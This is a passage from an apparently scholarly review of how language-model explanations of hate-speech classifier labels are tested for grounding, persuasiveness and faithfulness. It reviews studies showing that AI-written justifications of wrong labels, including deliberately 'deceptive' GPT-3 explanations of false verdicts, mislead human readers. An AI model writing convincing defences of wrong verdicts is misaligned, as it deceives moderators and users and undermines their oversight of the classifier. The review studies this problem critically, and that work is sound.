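A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's output changes with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this for question answering in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced every occurrence of a value, usually a date, in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

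Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, and it attached citations to 94 percent of its claims from memory. An NLI check of the claims against the passages was no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from those based on the passages. The results are fairly encouraging for retrieval, since even Llama followed the altered passages for about 84 percent of claims. But models relied on memory more often when they could answer without the passages. For one Qwen model, the rate was 13.2 percent for such claims and 2.9 percent for the rest. General statements about discrimination are familiar material for a language model, so an explainer may draw on memory at a higher rate than these averages.

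The same approach would work for PEACE 2.0. The tester would keep the post, the label and the probability fixed, change only the retrieved passages, and compare the explanations. For the pool post, the comparisons might look like this:

| Change to the evidence | Expected result if the explanation depends on it |
|---|---|
| None; the explainer runs again on the same passages | Only random differences in wording |
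| A survey figure changes from 40 to 30 percent | Any mention of the figure changes to 30 percent |
| Passages about water safety replace those about Muslims | The claim about warnings from human rights bodies disappears |
| A definition covering only incitement to violence replaces a broader one | The explanation no longer argues that the post meets the definition |

The first row is the control. The counter-speech version of the pipeline generates text partly at random. If the explainer does too, its explanations may differ between runs even when nothing has changed. The tester would need to run each condition several times to separate this variation from the effect of the evidence.

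The result also depends on how the passages are edited. Abbas and colleagues first changed values in the text of the passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. For one model, the rate was 4.6 percent when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In PEACE 2.0, the tester should also change the passages before the language model summarizes them, or the test would miss any details that the summary drops or distorts.

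The explainer's interpretation of the post should stay much the same when the survey figure is altered, because it depends on the post. If the explainer received only passages on water safety and still wrote that human rights bodies had warned about portrayals of Muslims, that claim must have come from memory. If it repeated the altered survey figure, that would show that it had used the passage and that it would pass on an error in the collection.

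## Whether readers find the explanation convincing

Plausibility is how convincing readers find an explanation. Researchers measure it by asking them, so the result depends on who the readers are and what they already believe. An explanation can be plausible without being grounded. In the swimming pool example, many readers would probably accept the claim about hostile portrayals and harassment, although the retrieved passages didn't support it.

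### The ratings for PEACE 2.0

Damo and colleagues had three trained annotators rate 100 explanations. Half were about explicit hate and half about implicit hate. In each group, the language model wrote 25 with retrieval and 25 without. The annotators used five scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| Average rating | Explicit hate, with retrieval | Explicit hate, without | Implicit hate, with retrieval | Implicit hate, without |
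|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (correct grammar) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Soundness (logical coherence) | 4.88 | 4.56 | 4.80 | 4.58 |
| Informativeness (relevant context or facts) | 4.38 | 2.84 | 4.64 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (direct engagement with the post and its target) | 4.86 | 3.78 | 4.88 | 4.40 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.68 | 3.52 | 4.72 | 3.86 |
| Overall | 4.76 | 3.94 | 4.81 | 4.11 |

Retrieval raised the average score on every scale except fluency, which was already perfect. Informativeness rose most, by 1.54 points for explicit hate and 1.92 for implicit hate. This is partly to be expected, because explanations score higher on this scale for including facts, which retrieval supplies. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five scales. Without informativeness, the overall gain from retrieval shrinks from 0.82 to 0.64 points for explicit hate and from 0.70 to 0.39 for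 implicit hate.

Damo and colleagues stress that retrieval helps with subtle hate. The informativeness ratings support this, but persuasiveness rose less for implicit hate (0.86 points) than for explicit hate (1.16 points).

The system's explanations received high soundness ratings but low entailment scores. These results are compatible because an explanation can be coherent even if its sources don't support it. Damo and colleagues don't say whether the annotators saw the retrieved passages, which they would have needed to check for that support.

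### Limits of the study

All the posts in the sample were hateful, so the annotators never rated the justification of a false alarm, where the classifier labels a harmless post as hateful. Damo and colleagues also don't report how the classifier labeled these posts. It may well have missed some of the implicit ones, in which case the explainer had to justify labeling a hateful post "not hateful". None of the five scales measures whether the label is right, so a skillful defense of a wrong label could score high on all of them.

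The definition of persuasiveness also suits counter-speech better than moderation. Annotators judged whether a text could convince the hater and foster empathy in bystanders, but a moderator needs to know whether the post breaks the rules. An explanation could settle that without changing the mind of the person who wrote the post. The annotators also had to guess how haters and bystanders would react, and the study did not test those guesses.

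It is unclear whether the annotators knew which explanations used retrieval. Even if nobody told them, they could probably often tell from mentions of UN reports or EU surveys. An annotator who is impressed by official sources may then give higher marks for soundness and persuasiveness too. One way to check would be to add a third set of explanations, written from official passages on an unrelated topic. If these also scored higher than explanations without retrieval, the annotators would be responding to the appearance of evidence.

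Damo and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is designed for paired data. It ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. If retrieval had no effect, the two totals should be similar. The test is appropriate if the 25 explanations with retrieval and the 25 without were about the same 25 posts. The team had generated both versions for every post, so it could have sampled them that way, but it doesn't say that it did. If the posts were different, a test for independent samples would be the right choice. The choice of test probably makes no difference for informativeness, where the gaps are very large, but it could matter for soundness, where they are 0.32 and 0.22.

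The published averages don't quite match the described design either. Three annotators rating 25 explanations would produce 75 ratings per condition. The average of 75 whole numbers can round to 4.37 or 4.39, but not to 4.38, which is the informativeness score for explicit hate with retrieval. All the averages for individual scales are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 ratings, so perhaps only two annotators rated each explanation.

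None of this casts much doubt on the main result, that retrieval makes explanations of hateful posts more informative to read, but the study provides little evidence about whether they help a moderator decide.

### Ratings by members of targeted groups

An explanation that convinces most people may not convince the people the post attacks. Damo and colleagues don't describe the backgrounds of the PEACE 2.0 annotators, but they looked at this question in their counter-speech study. In that study, 26 volunteers each rated 90 replies to ten hateful messages and marked whether each reply was effective, meaning likely to change someone's mind. Damo and colleagues counted volunteers as in-group if they identified with at least one group the messages targeted.

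In-group volunteers found 43 percent of the replies written without retrieval effective, and 68 percent of those written with it. For the other volunteers, the figures were 53 and 71 percent. The figures without retrieval include the replies that came with the dataset, which fewer than one in five ratings marked as effective. When those are excluded, both sets of replies come from the same four language models, and retrieval raised the share found effective from 49 to 68 percent among in-group volunteers and from 62 to 71 percent among the others. Retrieval therefore still helped in-group volunteers more and narrowed the gap between the groups.

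In-group volunteers also gave lower average ratings for quality. For example, they rated the factuality of replies with retrieval at 2.25 out of 3, while other volunteers rated it at 2.50. (A more detailed table in the appendix shows the reverse, but its columns appear to be swapped, since the text and regression results match the main table.) Group membership alone no longer had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for which system produced each reply and which message it answered. In-group volunteers were instead harsher on particular systems, mostly those without retrieval.

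These results are weak evidence about any one group. The in-group included 13 women but only two Muslims and one person of color, and by the stated definition, a woman counted as in-group even when she rated a reply to an anti-Muslim message. Rating replies also differs from rating explanations, because a reply defends a group in public, while an explanation justifies a label to a moderator or to the person who wrote the post. Still, the results are a good reason to include members of targeted groups when testing explanations.

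### How explanations change judgments

People's ratings of an explanation don't show how it affects their own view of the post. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, using GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, the dataset in which three annotators had labeled each post. These were 25 tweets that no annotator had called hateful, 25 that one had, 25 that two had and 25 that all three had. The majority vote decided whether a tweet counted as hateful. Half of the tweets were therefore borderline, because one different vote would have changed their label.

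GPT-3 wrote two explanations for every tweet, one of why it was hateful and one of why it was not. The researchers then recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some saw only a tweet, while others also saw one or both explanations. Each tweet received three ratings in each condition, and different people took part in each round.

| What the raters saw | Average hatefulness, non-hateful tweets | Average hatefulness, hateful tweets |
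|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| An explanation of why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| An explanation of why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 |

The non-hateful tweets received an average rating 0.91 points higher with an explanation for "hateful" than with one for "not hateful". Without explanations, the hateful tweets scored 0.80 points higher than the non-hateful ones. The choice of explanation thus affected the ratings slightly more than whether the tweet was hateful.

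The size of the effect depended on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-3 to reason step by step, its explanations for "hateful" barely changed the ratings of non-hateful tweets (3.25), but its explanations for "not hateful" lowered them about as much as before (2.69).

Wang and colleagues also asked for ratings of the explanations on four of the five scales that PEACE 2.0 later used. For non-hateful tweets, explanations of the wrong label scored higher than those of the correct label on all four scales, averaging 3.37 against 3.03 for persuasiveness and 3.49 against 3.14 for soundness. With the step-by-step prompt, the two kinds of explanation scored about the same. Many of the non-hateful tweets contained slurs or other offensive language, which probably made the wrong label easier to defend. But false alarms often involve this kind of post, and no one could have told from the high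 ratings that the label was wrong.

One of the tweets said that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's posts. GPT-3 wrote that this was hateful because it downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology. The three raters who read this explanation gave it 2.0 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet two of them rated the tweet 4 for hatefulness, compared with one of the three raters who saw only the tweet.

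With three raters per tweet, a single person can change the majority verdict. The study's best-known figure is that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets. "Misclassify" means that the majority verdict with an explanation differed from the majority verdict of other raters who had seen none. Some verdicts would differ even without explanations. If each rater has a 70 percent chance of calling a borderline tweet hateful, two separate panels of three will disagree about 34 percent of the time. The researchers did not run a second panel without explanations to measure this, so it is unclear how many of the changed verdicts were due to the explanations. The shifts in the averages are better evidence, because every statistically significant shift after a one-sided explanation was toward the label it supported.

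### Showing both sides

When raters saw both explanations, the averages were almost the same as without any, so Wang and colleagues recommend showing both. But many individual verdicts still changed with the shorter explanations. Fewer changed with the step-by-step versions, but a pair of these averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 raters did not scroll down to read everything. Showing both sides seems to have prevented one-sided persuasion, but the study doesn't show that it made raters more accurate than reading the tweet alone.

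A newer experiment supports the idea more strongly. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany had to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose which law each post broke. One post called foreigners parasites and demanded their expulsion, which falls under the German law on incitement to hatred. A third of the participants had no help from AI, a third saw one suggested law with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

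When the advice was wrong, 46 percent of those who saw a single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides, even though the researchers had given the wrong law the stronger arguments. When the advice was right, 86.7 percent chose correctly with a single suggestion and 82.0 percent with arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking these rates at face value, the single suggestion would lead to more correct reports only if the AI were right more than about 86 percent of the time. With correct advice, the median decision took longer with arguments on both sides (236 seconds) than with a single suggestion (204 seconds).

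Wrong advice misled the most people when it was nearly right, such as when it named the law on incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. Advice that named an irrelevant law misled far fewer people.

Unlike hate speech moderators, participants chose among laws for posts that were all illegal, and the analysis left out people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show how either design affects false alarms. It also had no group that saw a wrong suggestion without a justification, so the low accuracy with single suggestions may come from the suggestion itself as much as from the reasons given for it.

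### Why a convincing defense of a wrong label does harm

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations, using news headlines and trivia. The 1,192 participants rated how true 20 statements were, saw an AI system's verdict on each and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong. For news headlines, wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. The explanations of wrong verdicts were also more persuasive than those of correct ones.

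The researchers call these explanations deceptive, but producing them requires no intent to deceive. They gave GPT-3 a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because". An explainer does the same task when it has to justify a classifier's mistake. The researchers selected the best explanations and checked them by hand, so the effect may be weaker for typical output.

A moderator who sees "I live with two Muslims" with only the label "hateful, 0.81" will look for something hateful, find nothing and suspect a mistake. An explainer removes that warning sign by supplying a reason, which might read: "This message singles people out by their religion and presents living with them as remarkable. Surveys show that many Muslims in the EU face harassment." The second sentence is accurate and comes from an official source, which makes the explanation harder to dismiss. A busy moderator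 may then remove a harmless post they would otherwise have left up.

A convincing explanation is useful evidence that a label is right only if explanations of wrong labels tend to be less convincing. Suppose that 80 of 100 flagged posts are hateful and that a moderator finds 90 percent of the explanations convincing, whether or not the label is right. The moderator will then be convinced by 72 explanations of correct labels and 18 of wrong ones. Of those 90 posts, 80 percent are hateful, the same share as before the moderator read the explanations. If only 30 percent of the explanations of wrong labels were convincing, the share would rise to 92 percent (72 out of 78). The ratings from Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was closer to the first case, at least for non-hateful tweets. No comparable figures exist for PEACE 2.0, because its annotators rated only explanations of hateful posts.

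Readers may still become more confident. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. GPT-4's explanations made them more confident and their decisions more consistent, but also drew them toward GPT-4's labels when these differed from the reference labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) similarly found that people who saw a language model's explanations while labeling data agreed more with the model's labels and with each other. A platform that introduced such a tool could take its moderators' increased confidence and consistency as a sign of success, when they were partly making the same mistakes.

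People can sometimes resist bad explanations. Liartis and colleagues found that annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the label was wrong, and Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) observed in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that professional moderators often ignore generic explanations. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, explanations were less persuasive when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict. Noticing this flaw helped protect people, but a tendency to think carefully or low trust in AI did not reliably do so. The explanation of the post about living with two Muslims has the same flaw, because the survey on harassment does not logically support the verdict.

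## Whether the explanation reflects what moved the classifier

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If it doesn't, the judge's mistake can have legal consequences. A judge who saw only the prediction would at least know that the reasons were missing.

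Readers' ratings can't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matches the model's computation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The high ratings for PEACE 2.0 are therefore evidence of plausibility only. Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that when a separate component trained on human-written explanations puts a model's decision into words, the text isn't guaranteed to be faithful. PEACE 2.0 uses a general-purpose language model as its explainer, but given the inputs that model receives, its explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful either.

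### Two classifiers, one explanation

Consider the invented post "Muslims are a disease in this town" and two classifiers that both return "hateful, 0.95" for it. The group-name classifier returns this result because of the word "Muslims", and would flag almost any sentence containing it. The insult classifier returns it because of the word "disease", and would also flag "Immigrants are a disease." The argument that a written explanation can't tell them apart has three steps:

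1. The explainer receives only the post, the label, the probability and a summary of passages that depend on the post alone.
2. Both classifiers return the same label and the same probability.
3. The explainer therefore gets the same prompt in both cases, and is equally likely to write any given explanation.

In symbols:

P(explanation | post, label, probability, classifier) = P(explanation | post, label, probability)

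Once the post, label and probability are fixed, the choice of classifier doesn't affect the explanation, so a reader who already has all three learns nothing more about the classifier from the explanation.

Suppose the explainer writes, "This message is hateful because it compares Muslims to a disease." That is a good reason to call the message hateful, but it describes the decision correctly only if the classifier relies on the insult, not if it relies on the group name. Generating more explanations doesn't help. If the explainer blames the group name in a share *q* of its explanations and the insult in the rest, it is right with frequency *q* for the group-name classifier and 1 − *q* for the insult classifier. The average across the two classifiers is one half for any *q*.

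Two real classifiers seldom return exactly the same probability. If the insult classifier returned 0.93, the two prompts would differ in that number, and the explainer might word its text differently. But the probability doesn't show which word produced it. The explanation can contain no more information about the classifier than the label and the probability, which PEACE 2.0 already displays.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions on every input. The group-name classifier and the insult classifier agree on this post but disagree on "I live with two Muslims", so the principle does not require the same explanation for both, and a faithful method should explain them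 differently.

### When an explainer is right without access

The explainer has no access to what moved the classifier, but its explanation can still be right. If the classifier relies on the words that a sensible reader would point to, the explainer can identify those words from the post alone.

*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) provides good evidence of this. Lu and Ma gave GPT-4 short newsgroup posts with their topic labels and asked it to pick the words that most supported the topic. They then replaced those words with blanks and measured how far the probability from a fine-tuned BERT classifier fell. The average fall was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the words with the highest attention weights (numbers inside BERT that control how much each token draws on the others) and 0.27 for words chosen with a simple gradient method. Two methods that query the classifier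 on many altered versions of a text did better than GPT-4, with average falls of 0.69 for LIME and 0.89 for Shapley values (both explained below).

GPT-4 thus did better without access to the classifier than some methods did with it. But the test used only 89 texts, and a classifier that sorts posts by topic probably does rely on the words that ought to matter. An explainer that assumes this will be wrong when the classifier relies on something else, which is when a moderator most needs an accurate explanation. No one could tell that GPT-4's choices were good until Lu and Ma altered the texts and ran the classifier again.

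A stronger language model might do better by drawing on published research about hate speech classifiers. For instance, it could add that such classifiers often flag posts merely for naming Muslims. That warning would be useful, but the model would also give it for the insult classifier. Suppose 100 classifiers return "hateful, 0.95" for the post, 70 of them because of the group name. The best strategy is to attribute every score to the group name, which is right for 70 classifiers. A better language model can't raise that number while the prompt stays the same.

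To do better, the explainer needs information from the classifier itself. *CAuSE* (2025) gives its language model the classifier's internal representation of the input, so the first step of the argument no longer holds. The system is built for classifiers that take both images and text, such as those that detect hateful memes. Its explanations may still be unfaithful, because nobody has a set of correct explanations of what moved the classifier. The system learns from human explanations instead, so it could still learn to write what people find natural.

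Some readers only want a justification of the label and do not need a faithful explanation. A user whose post was removed may want to know which rule it broke, and a moderator may want help reading a coded phrase. An unfaithful explanation can even improve decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, although its highlights would misrepresent how the model works.

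This defense is fair for explanations that are presented as justifications. But Damo and colleagues describe theirs as "helping users understand the rationale behind the decision". A moderator who takes that literally may be misled about how the classifier treats other posts.

### Classifiers that react to group names

The two invented classifiers closely resemble those in an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues. Their ordinary BERT classifiers wrongly flagged about 22 percent of harmless news articles that mentioned group names. They also trained versions meant to rely less on those names. They scored how much a word moves the classifier by replacing the word with padding and recording the change in the difference between the "hateful" and "not hateful" scores. They repeated this with varied surrounding words from a language model and averaged the results, so that a word's score wouldn't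 depend on one particular context. During training, they added the squared scores of 25 group names to the loss, which pushed the classifier to give those names little weight of their own.

On held-out posts from Gab, ordinary BERT and BERT trained with the strong version of the penalty performed about equally well. Their average F1 scores over ten training runs were 67.9 and 66.7 out of 100, a smaller gap than the usual variation between runs. On the news articles, the penalty reduced the share wrongly flagged from 22 to 10 percent. Deleting the group names from all texts reduced false alarms by about as much, but lowered F1 on the Gab posts to 63.4.

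The most influential words also changed. For ordinary BERT, the top 20 included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "mosques", along with many slurs. With the penalty, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places, and words such as "infection", "poisoned" and "rotting" entered the top 20. So did "stayed" and "ought", which have no obvious link to hate. The team had trained the classifier to lower the scores of group names, so the drop in false alarms is better evidence than their fall in the ranking that the classifier really changed.

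Someone who compared only F1 scores would think the two classifiers were interchangeable, and an explainer would describe their decisions the same way whenever they agreed. The word "mosques" in the list also suggests that an ordinary BERT classifier might flag the swimming pool post just because it mentions a mosque.

The problem extends beyond BERT classifiers built by researchers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined five commercial moderation services and found that words such as "gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" contributed most to their false alarms. Group names can also make a classifier miss hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested large language models as classifiers on hateful sentences in which only the name of the group changed. Hy4 missed 8.3 percentage points more of the sentences about women than of the same sentences about six other groups, and DeepSeek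 missed 4.4 points more. The study found no clear excess of missed hate speech for the other groups. Newer models may therefore have different biases, but an explainer without access to the model still could not detect them from a single post.

### How researchers check word scores

Attribution methods avoid the two-classifier problem because they run the classifier or read its internal values. LIME deletes random sets of words from a post, records the classifier's output for each version, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the words present. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. Some researchers read off the attention weights.

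These methods often give different answers for the same post, so researchers need a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that became standard. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label for the post *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

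If the highlighted words drove the decision, removing them should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, so sufficiency should be low. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the words are sufficient. In the earlier study of necessity and sufficiency by Balkır and colleagues, a high sufficiency score meant the words were sufficient.

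The table applies both measures to the post "Muslims are a disease in this town", using invented probabilities. The classifiers' output for the whole post is 0.95 in every row.

| Classifier | Highlighted word | Probability without the word | Probability for the word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-name | Muslims | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Group-name | disease | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
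| Insult | Muslims | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Insult | disease | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

Highlighting "Muslims" scores better on both measures for the group-name classifier, while highlighting "disease" scores better on both for the insult classifier. A few extra runs of the classifier reveal this difference, which no explanation based only on the original output could show.

A score means little without a baseline, because some classifiers lose confidence whichever words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings of the words. For a BERT-based classifier of movie reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.19 with LIME, 0.13 with attention weights and 0.06 with random rankings. On a fact-checking task, attention weights scored barely higher than random rankings (0.037 against 0.034), while LIME scored 0.21.

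Another check compares the model's highlights with those of human annotators. A common measure of overlap divides the number of words highlighted by both by the number highlighted by either. Suppose an annotator highlights "are a disease". An accurate attribution for the group-name classifier highlights "Muslims" and scores 0, while a false one that highlights "disease" scores one third. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, and a method can score lower because it reveals a bias. In the movie review test, attention weights matched the human highlights better than LIME did, although LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness.

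High overlap can also hide a classifier's reliance on group names, because people highlight those names too. Muscato and colleagues show a post that attacks supporters of immigration and of "islamic culture". All three annotators highlighted "islamic", but only one highlighted "idiot". A classifier that flags every post containing "islamic" would score reasonably well on overlap for this post.

### Training classifiers on human highlights

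If the words people highlight in a post show good reasons for its label, training on them might make a classifier rely on better reasons. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried this in *HateXplain* with 20,148 posts they collected from Twitter and Gab. Annotators had highlighted an average of about 5 words per hateful or offensive post. During fine-tuning, the researchers added a penalty when BERT's attention weights differed from these highlights.

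*Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) uses the same posts in a method called masked rationale prediction, which adds a training stage before the usual fine-tuning. BERT receives the whole post, along with the human marks for some of its words, and learns to predict the missing marks. It has to use the context, since the same word can be part of the reason in one post and harmless in another. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels alone.

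The table compares both methods with ordinary BERT. Token F1 is another measure of overlap with human highlights.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Attention trained on highlights | Masked rationale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| Token F1 (LIME) | 0.468 | 0.452 | 0.501 |
| Comprehensiveness (LIME) | 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
| Comprehensiveness (attention) | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.479 |
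| Sufficiency (LIME) | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.012 |
| Sufficiency (attention) | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.067 |

Masked rationale prediction did better than ordinary BERT on every measure except sufficiency with attention weights. With LIME, HateXplain's own method of training on highlights raised comprehensiveness but slightly reduced the overlap with those highlights. With attention weights, it lowered comprehensiveness and made sufficiency much worse. Whether the training made the model's highlights more faithful therefore depends on the attribution method.

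These comparisons also involve three different classifiers, so a higher comprehensiveness score may mean that the highlights are more accurate or that the new classifier is more sensitive to missing words. A random baseline for each classifier would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither study's results table includes one.

Both methods did reduce bias. On a measure of how well classifiers separate harmless posts about a group from hateful or offensive posts about others, ordinary BERT scored 0.709, HateXplain's method scored 0.745, and masked rationale prediction scored 0.748. This is arguably the more useful result for moderation because it directly concerns false alarms.

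### How well the measures agree

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness, small changes in how researchers calculate them shouldn't matter much. Muscato and colleagues tested this in 2026 with about ten versions of BERT-based classifiers on HateXplain and a similar number on Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments. They calculated each measure in its standard form, which deletes words, and in a "soft" form, which scales down each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance score. In the soft test of comprehensiveness, for example, a word with a score of 0.3 keeps 70 percent of its strength.

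The standard and soft forms agreed poorly. For comprehensiveness, the correlation across classifiers was 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. For sufficiency, it was −0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese, so classifiers that did well on one form tended to do badly on the other. One English classifier had the best standard sufficiency of the ten (−0.033) but the third-worst soft sufficiency (0.334).

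These correlations are rough because each is based on few classifiers. With ten data points, a measured correlation of 0.41 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study also took all its highlights from attention weights, so the measures might agree better with LIME or Shapley values. But the results don't justify treating the two forms as interchangeable, and a developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

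Muscato and colleagues also report that comprehensiveness and sufficiency correlate negatively, at −0.52 in English and −0.74 in Portuguese for the standard forms. A lower sufficiency score is better, so classifiers that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. This is one of the study's more reassuring findings, although the researchers call it a trade-off.

The team also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of highlights on 40 posts by judging whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. The raters saw the post, the prediction and the highlights but couldn't run the classifier, so they could only judge whether the words looked influential. Their ratings therefore measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

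Another weakness is that deleting words produces odd text. BERT learned from whole posts, so its probability may fall because "are a in this town" is not a normal sentence, rather than because the missing words were the reason for the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far this can distort the scores by adding a component that detects missing words and changes the model's output only in those cases. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for highlights based on attention weights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. Developers are unlikely to do this by accident, but the result shows that even random highlights can score highly. Replacing words with natural alternatives, as Balkır and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

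Researchers rely on such indirect measures because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, they can't observe a model's decision-making directly. Each measure has its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method ever to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For a moderation tool, that would mean testing attributions separately on false alarms and on implicit hate speech.

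### What word scores leave out

A list of word scores gives each word its own score, but a word's effect often depends on other words. In the swimming pool post, "their rules" refers to Muslims only because the previous sentence mentions a "mosque". If a classifier responds to that combination, deleting either part could remove the whole effect. A method that deletes one word at a time would then attribute the full effect to each part, although neither has any effect alone. Shapley values would split the effect between them, but the scores still wouldn't show that the words depend on each other.

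Even accurate highlights can mislead, because people read human reasons into them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words can also carry information through their position or number, although researchers had generally regarded such highlights as faithful because the second component sees nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to predict such systems' decisions on movie reviews from only the positions of the highlights, and it was right up to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The original systems could therefore have used the positions, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

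Jacovi and Goldberg also object to calling a model's highlights a "rationale", because the word suggests that the model chose them to justify its decision. Moderators can misread BERT's highlights in a similar way. If an attribution correctly highlights "disease" in the post about Muslims, a moderator may conclude that BERT recognizes dehumanizing comparisons, when it may respond only to the word and also flag "Heart disease is common in this town."

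## How to test a written explanation against the classifier

When an explanation highlights words in a post, researchers can test it by deleting those words and running the classifier again. This is harder with a written explanation, which may give reasons such as "dehumanizing language" that don't correspond to particular words. Researchers can instead change the input and see whether the explanation changes to match, or show the explanation to people and measure whether it helps them predict the classifier's labels for other posts.

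### Inserting words and rebuilding the input

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests models that answer a question and explain the answer. In its insertion test, a program adds a few words to the input until the answer changes. The new explanation should mention at least one of the added words, since they changed the answer.

In one example, a model had to decide how a description of a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra relates to the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the program changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention "blue".

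The team ran this test on versions of T5, a language model from Google, trained on three datasets. Some insertions changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. The team found such an insertion for 31 to 37 percent of inputs on entailment, 43 to 52 percent on common sense, and 49 to 59 percent on multiple-choice questions, depending on the version.

Their reconstruction test turns the explanation into a new input, which should produce the same answer. In the common-sense task, the model reads two sentences and picks the one that makes no sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the second and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, the model picked the explanation as the sentence that makes no sense. Such contradictions occurred for 23 to 40 percent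 of inputs. On the entailment task, the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs, and the answer changed for roughly a fifth of the rebuilt ones.

A failed test doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. An inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input, which the explanation may correctly name. Passing is even less conclusive, and Atanasova and colleagues warn that a model with perfect results on both tests could still write unfaithful explanations.

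Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other to see whether its answers and explanations fit together. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could produce its answer and a matching explanation through unrelated internal processes. They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed from test to test.

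### When one model predicts and another explains

Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs, all of which connected the explanation to the answer. Two used a single model for both, and two used separate models but gave the explanation as input to the model that chose the answer. In PEACE 2.0, the classifier and the explainer share no parameters, and the classifier never receives the explanation. A consistency test on PEACE 2.0 therefore measures how well the explainer predicts what influenced the classifier's output.

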